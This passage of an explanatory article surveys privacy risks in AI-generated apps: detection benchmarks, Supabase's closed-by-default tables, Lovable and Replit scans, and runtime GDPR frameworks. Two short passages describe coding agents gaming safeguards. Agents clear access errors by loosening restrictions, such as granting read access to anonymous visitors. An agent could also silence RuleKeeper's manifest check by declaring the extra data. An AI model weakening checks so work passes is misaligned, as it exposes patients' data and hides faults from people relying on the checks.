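Experience may not help much. In *Potential and Problems in Detecting Privacy Risks in Source Code*, Gurjar, Ma and colleagues cite a test of 99 developers in which the more experienced ones were no better at recognising code that processes sensitive data. They also cite a 2018 survey of 36 developers, almost half of whom had never heard of a privacy impact assessment, a standard way to examine a system's privacy risks before building it. Access to an expert may not be enough either. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which developers were reluctant to consult the privacy expert available to them.

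### People who can't read the code

If these developers distrust the generated access rules, they can read them, rewrite them or show them to a colleague, but the nurse who vibe-codes the medication app can only use the app or ask the agent about it.

The nurse knows what the clinic needs and can see some privacy faults on the screen. An unnecessary blood type field on the registration form is easy to notice and probably easy to remove. The nurse could also create a carer account and check whether it shows the notes. But the screens won't show whether Ben can query the database directly for Ana's notes, whether the error log also contains them, or whether the app will ever delete them.

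Workplaces may not provide a reviewer either. Axios reports that employees without engineering or security training are publishing internal tools, often without company oversight. RedAccess, the firm that found about 380,000 public apps and other web assets, told Axios that some vibe-coding tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and that search engines had indexed many of them. Someone making a first app may be less likely than a programmer to look for such a setting.

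### Finding GDPR violations automatically

An automated reviewer could help people who can't review the code themselves. *GDPR-Bench-Android* tests how well 11 current methods identify GDPR violations. The methods include eight language models, an agent that examines code in several steps, and a rule-based analyser. The benchmark uses 1,951 examples that people labelled in 15 open-source Android apps, covering 23 articles of the GDPR.

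In one task, each method had to rank the articles that a piece of code was most likely to violate. In the other, it had to list every article that applied to a short piece of code. This table shows the best result at each level of detail.

| Task | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the right article first, given the line | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.60% |
| Rank the right article first, given the whole file | Multi-step agent | 17.38% |
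| List every article that applies to a piece of code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.75% (macro-F1) |

The rule-based analyser scored only 1.86% on the line-level task.

The line-level task is the least realistic of the three because it assumes someone has already found the suspicious line. A reviewer of a generated app normally starts with whole files, and on those the best method ranked the right article first only about one time in six. A missing protection may also leave no line to flag. If nobody wrote code to delete old medication logs, for example, a tool has to detect that the code is missing.

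The 5.75% looks disastrous, but it needs some explanation. For each article, the F1 score combines precision P, the share of a method's reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases that it reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each GDPR article, with rare articles counting as much as common ones. A method that scored 60% on two of 23 articles and zero on the others would average 5.2%. A method with a low macro-F1 could therefore perform decently on a few articles, although it would be a poor general check for GDPR compliance.

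The researchers point out that a line of code that reads a phone's device identifier can be lawful or unlawful depending on its context. The Android detector had the same difficulty with Chatous. The models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but they would still need that context.

### Recognising code that handles sensitive data

Gurjar and colleagues studied the easier task of deciding whether code processes sensitive data at all. They collected 57 Python fragments that did and 57 that didn't, each about 100 lines long. They asked three chat models to classify the fragments. They also trained several smaller models on part of the collection and tested them on the rest.

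The best of the trained models, Mistral 7B, was right 92% of the time. ChatGPT 4 scored 73% and Gemini 58%, while ChatGPT 3.5 scored 50%, the same as guessing on this collection. The chat models consistently missed code for geofencing, which detects when a phone enters or leaves an area, and often missed demographic data. Gemini also wrongly classified general image-processing code as handling financial data from receipts.

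The models are old and the sample is small. The 92% may also be too high for unfamiliar projects, because the fragments came from 53 code repositories, and the same repository could have supplied both training and test examples.

A tool like this could list places for a reviewer to check, such as the medication app's blood type field, dose times and notes, but it wouldn't show which of them is a problem.

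### Code that grants access unless told otherwise

Microsoft has tried automated review on a specific access fault in its own software. Aloraini and Haslam (2026), in *Surfacing Hidden Privacy Risks in Code*, call this fault "Default Grant Access", meaning that the code allows access unless a developer has explicitly blocked it. In simplified code, the medication app could have either of these checks on a patient's notes:

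```
// risky: allows everyone except the roles listed
if role == "carer": deny
else: allow

// sound: denies everyone except the patient
if user == note.patient: allow
else: deny
```

A tester who tries only the carer's account will find nothing wrong, because neither version lets a carer read the notes. But the risky version already lets Ben read Ana's notes, and if the clinic later adds a pharmacist role, every pharmacist will be able to read them too.

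Aloraini and Haslam used a language model to look for such code in pull requests, proposed changes that developers review before adding them to a program. Their first version produced too many false alarms, so they built a second that looked up relevant examples, including code from known incidents, before assessing each change. They compared the two on nine production repositories with more than 183,000 methods (named blocks of code that perform a task).

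The second version found more than twice as many confirmed privacy issues, but its false-positive rate didn't improve significantly. If that rate is the share of warnings that were wrong, reviewers also got about twice as many false warnings. TypeScript, a common language for web apps, was one of the two languages with the most false positives. Aloraini and Haslam don't report how many issues both versions missed, so the second version may still have missed most of them.

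### What misses and false alarms cost

A tool's error rates matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 20 of which contain a privacy fault, and a person needs ten minutes to check each warning. The table compares two hypothetical tools.

| | Sensitive tool | Selective tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty functions it flags | 90% | 50% |
| Share of sound functions it flags by mistake | 10% | 1% |
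| Faults found | 18 | 10 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 10 |
| Warnings that are correct | 16% | 50% |
| Time needed to check the warnings | 19 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A team that handles medical data might reasonably spend 19 hours to find 18 faults. That time would be harder to justify if the tool produced a similar number of warnings after every update, and people who see five false alarms for every real fault may start to dismiss warnings without reading them. The selective tool takes much less work, but a clean result doesn't prove that the app is safe, because the tool misses half of the faults.

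Neither tool solves the nurse's problem. Someone who can't judge the warnings would probably ask the coding agent to fix them all. With the sensitive tool, that means changing 98 functions that were fine, and any of those changes could break a feature or introduce a new fault.

### Protections that need no request

Some protections apply even if the user never mentions privacy and nobody reviews the code. This table compares three kinds.

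| Protection | Faults it can catch | What people still have to decide | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase's closed tables | Tables that nobody meant to open | Who may read which records | None found |
| Lovable's scan before publication | Missing access rules and some faulty ones | Whether the access rules suit the app | None found |
| Frameworks that enforce GDPR rules | Some forbidden access, and use of data beyond what the developer declared | The purposes, and the data each one needs | Tests on one small application |

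None of them makes sure that an app deletes old data. Only RuleKeeper, one of the frameworks, limits how much data an app uses.

### Tables that start closed

Supabase's old default let all visitors, logged in or not, read, add, change and delete records in a new table unless row-level security stopped them. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced that new tables would start closed instead. Supabase began making this the default for new projects on 30 May 2026 and scheduled the change for existing projects for 30 October. Abbi Labs reports that it has applied to them since then.

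Supabase says that when it started, a person reviewed each database change and secured new tables as part of that review. Agents and AI platforms now create tables too, often without anyone reading the code.

A developer now has to *grant* a class of users permission to use each new table. Supabase's *Securing your API* explains that grants work alongside row-level security and determine who can reach a table at all. The table below shows what happens to the medication log if the generator never turns on row-level security. Entry 17 is Ana's and entry 18 is Ben's.

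| Who asks | Old default | New default, no grant | New default, logged-in users may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opens her log in the app | 17 | Error | 17 |
| Ben asks the database for every entry | 17, 18 | Error | 17, 18 |
| A stranger with the public key asks for every entry | 17, 18 | Error | Error |

The new default works best for tables that the app's pages never use. For example, an agent might copy the medication log into a temporary table while reorganising the database and fail to delete the copy. Under the old default, the copy could be open to strangers. Now it stays closed because nothing in the app uses it.

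The app does need `dose_log`, so the agent has to grant access to it. If the agent forgets, the database returns an error that includes the command to fix it. Supabase points out that this lets agents correct themselves. But agents already tend to clear errors by loosening restrictions, and the command in the announcement's sample error grants read access to `anon`, the role for visitors who haven't logged in. An agent that ran this command on `dose_log` and did nothing else would let strangers read the log again.

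Supabase therefore tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the access rules as a unit. For reading the medication log, the unit could look like this:

```
grant select on dose_log to authenticated;
alter table dose_log enable row level security;
create policy "read own log" on dose_log
  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

Here `authenticated` means logged-in users. The code grants nothing to `anon`, so the database would reject a query from anyone who hasn't logged in, even if someone later loosened the row-level rule.

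The change doesn't address unnecessary data or old records. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so it won't have automatically closed the 16,326 readable databases in UpGuard's September scan. The default has covered all projects for only about five weeks, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of tables created before and after it.

In April, Supabase (2026) also released a preview of a tool that runs read queries as any role and shows which row-level access rules apply. A developer could use it to check the rules on the medication log without writing a separate program, but would first have to turn it on and know which records each person should see.

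### Checks before publication

Some app builders now check an app when its creator tries to publish it. Lovable runs an automatic scan that takes about 10 to 15 seconds and looks for common problems, including missing row-level rules and gaps in authorization. The scan can repair some of them without asking, but only if the repair won't affect how the app works. This limit is sensible, but it may exclude some important repairs. If the medication app's pages depend on an access rule that is too loose, tightening it could break them, so the nurse would probably get a warning instead.

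A warning doesn't necessarily stop publication. Administrators can set Lovable to block the publication of apps with unresolved critical findings, and this setting is on by default for new Enterprise workspaces. A hospital's IT department might have such a workspace, but a nurse working alone probably wouldn't.

According to Lovable's *Security view*, publishing an app triggers only the quick scan. A user has to start the more thorough "Deep scan" or ask for it in the chat. The results apply to one version of the code, so an app that passed needs another scan after the agent changes it.

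Replit similarly checks changed files for common insecure patterns and hard-coded secrets while its agent builds an app, and it scans the app again before publication. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a setting that determines whether a critical finding blocks publication. Replit also has a security agent that audits code for several kinds of vulnerability, including "privacy vulnerabilities". The audit could cover more than access control, but there appear to be no published results on what it catches.

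Scans of this kind are good at finding tables without any row-level rules. An always-true rule is harder to judge because it is appropriate for some tables. Lovable's scan keeps track of an app's context, which might help. Lovable acknowledged in *Secure vibe coding* that an earlier version of its scan sometimes missed incorrect database setups.

Neither company seems to have released figures on how many faults its scan catches or misses, or on how often users publish despite a warning. The outside scans of Lovable apps can't supply these figures, because they cover apps of different ages and don't record what each creator saw before publishing.

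### Enforcing rules while the app runs

Another approach puts a layer of software between an application and its data, where it can block forbidden operations as they happen. Kalinowski and colleagues compared three frameworks that do this for web applications.

RuleKeeper, which blocked the excessive database request in the blog test described earlier, takes its rules from a manifest, a list in which the developer declares the allowed data, the purpose and the legal basis for each operation.

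Fontus attaches a label to each piece of personal data, recording whose data it is, what the app may use it for and who may receive it. If the program copies part of the text, the copy keeps the label. In the medication app, the label on Ana's note could allow its use only for her own medical record. If the app then tried to send the note to an outside monitoring service, Fontus could block the transfer, but only if the developer had marked that part of the code as sending data out.

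The GDPR-MFOTL framework keeps a history of events, such as the collection of a piece of data or a person's consent to a particular use. When an app tries to use the data, the framework searches the history for consent or another legal ground, and blocks the use if it finds neither.

The researchers built the same small blog application for each framework and tested which of the GDPR's requirements the framework actually enforced.

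| Requirement | RuleKeeper | Fontus | GDPR-MFOTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use data only for the declared purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use no more data than the purpose needs | Up to the declared maximum | No | No |
| Delete data when the purpose ends | No | No | No |
| Keep unauthorised people out | By role | No | No |
| Let people withdraw consent | No | No | Yes |
| Let people correct and export their data | No | No | Yes |

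Fontus comes closest to enforcing a time limit on storage, since its labels can include a period during which the app may use the data, but it doesn't delete the data when that period ends. GDPR-MFOTL lets users delete their data, but it doesn't automatically delete data that are no longer necessary.

GDPR-MFOTL fails on purpose limitation because of how it collects consent. Its browser extension normally records a person's agreement to marketing as consent for every field in the form. A patient who agreed to receive a newsletter could therefore be recorded as consenting to the use of their medication notes for marketing.

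RuleKeeper's access control has a different weakness. Its policy lists the roles that may perform each operation, and Kalinowski and colleagues confirmed that it blocked an ordinary user from a function reserved for advertisers. In the medication app, it could stop carers from opening the notes page. But Ana and Ben are both patients, so a check based only on roles would treat them alike. The app would still need its own rule to stop Ben from opening Ana's notes.

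The frameworks also slow applications down. With 50 simultaneous users who had all given consent, RuleKeeper added about 51 milliseconds to the average response time and Fontus about 36, delays that few people would notice. With 500 users, RuleKeeper added 1.1 seconds and Fontus 3.5. GDPR-MFOTL crashed when several people used it at once, so the researchers could test it with only one user.

A vibe coder would struggle to adopt any of the three frameworks. RuleKeeper works with one set of web technologies, Fontus with Java, and GDPR-MFOTL with a restricted form of Python. None of these fits a typical Lovable app, in which the browser queries a Supabase database directly. Kalinowski and colleagues tested the frameworks on applications they wrote and configured themselves. Their results therefore show what the frameworks can enforce when set up correctly, but not whether they would reduce privacy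 faults in generated software.

An AI agent could perhaps do the setup, but it might declare that the app needs everything its code already uses. Before an app runs, RuleKeeper compares the manifest with the source code and reports any mismatch, which the developer can resolve by changing either one. If the registration code collected a blood type that the manifest didn't list, an agent could clear the error by adding blood type to the manifest.
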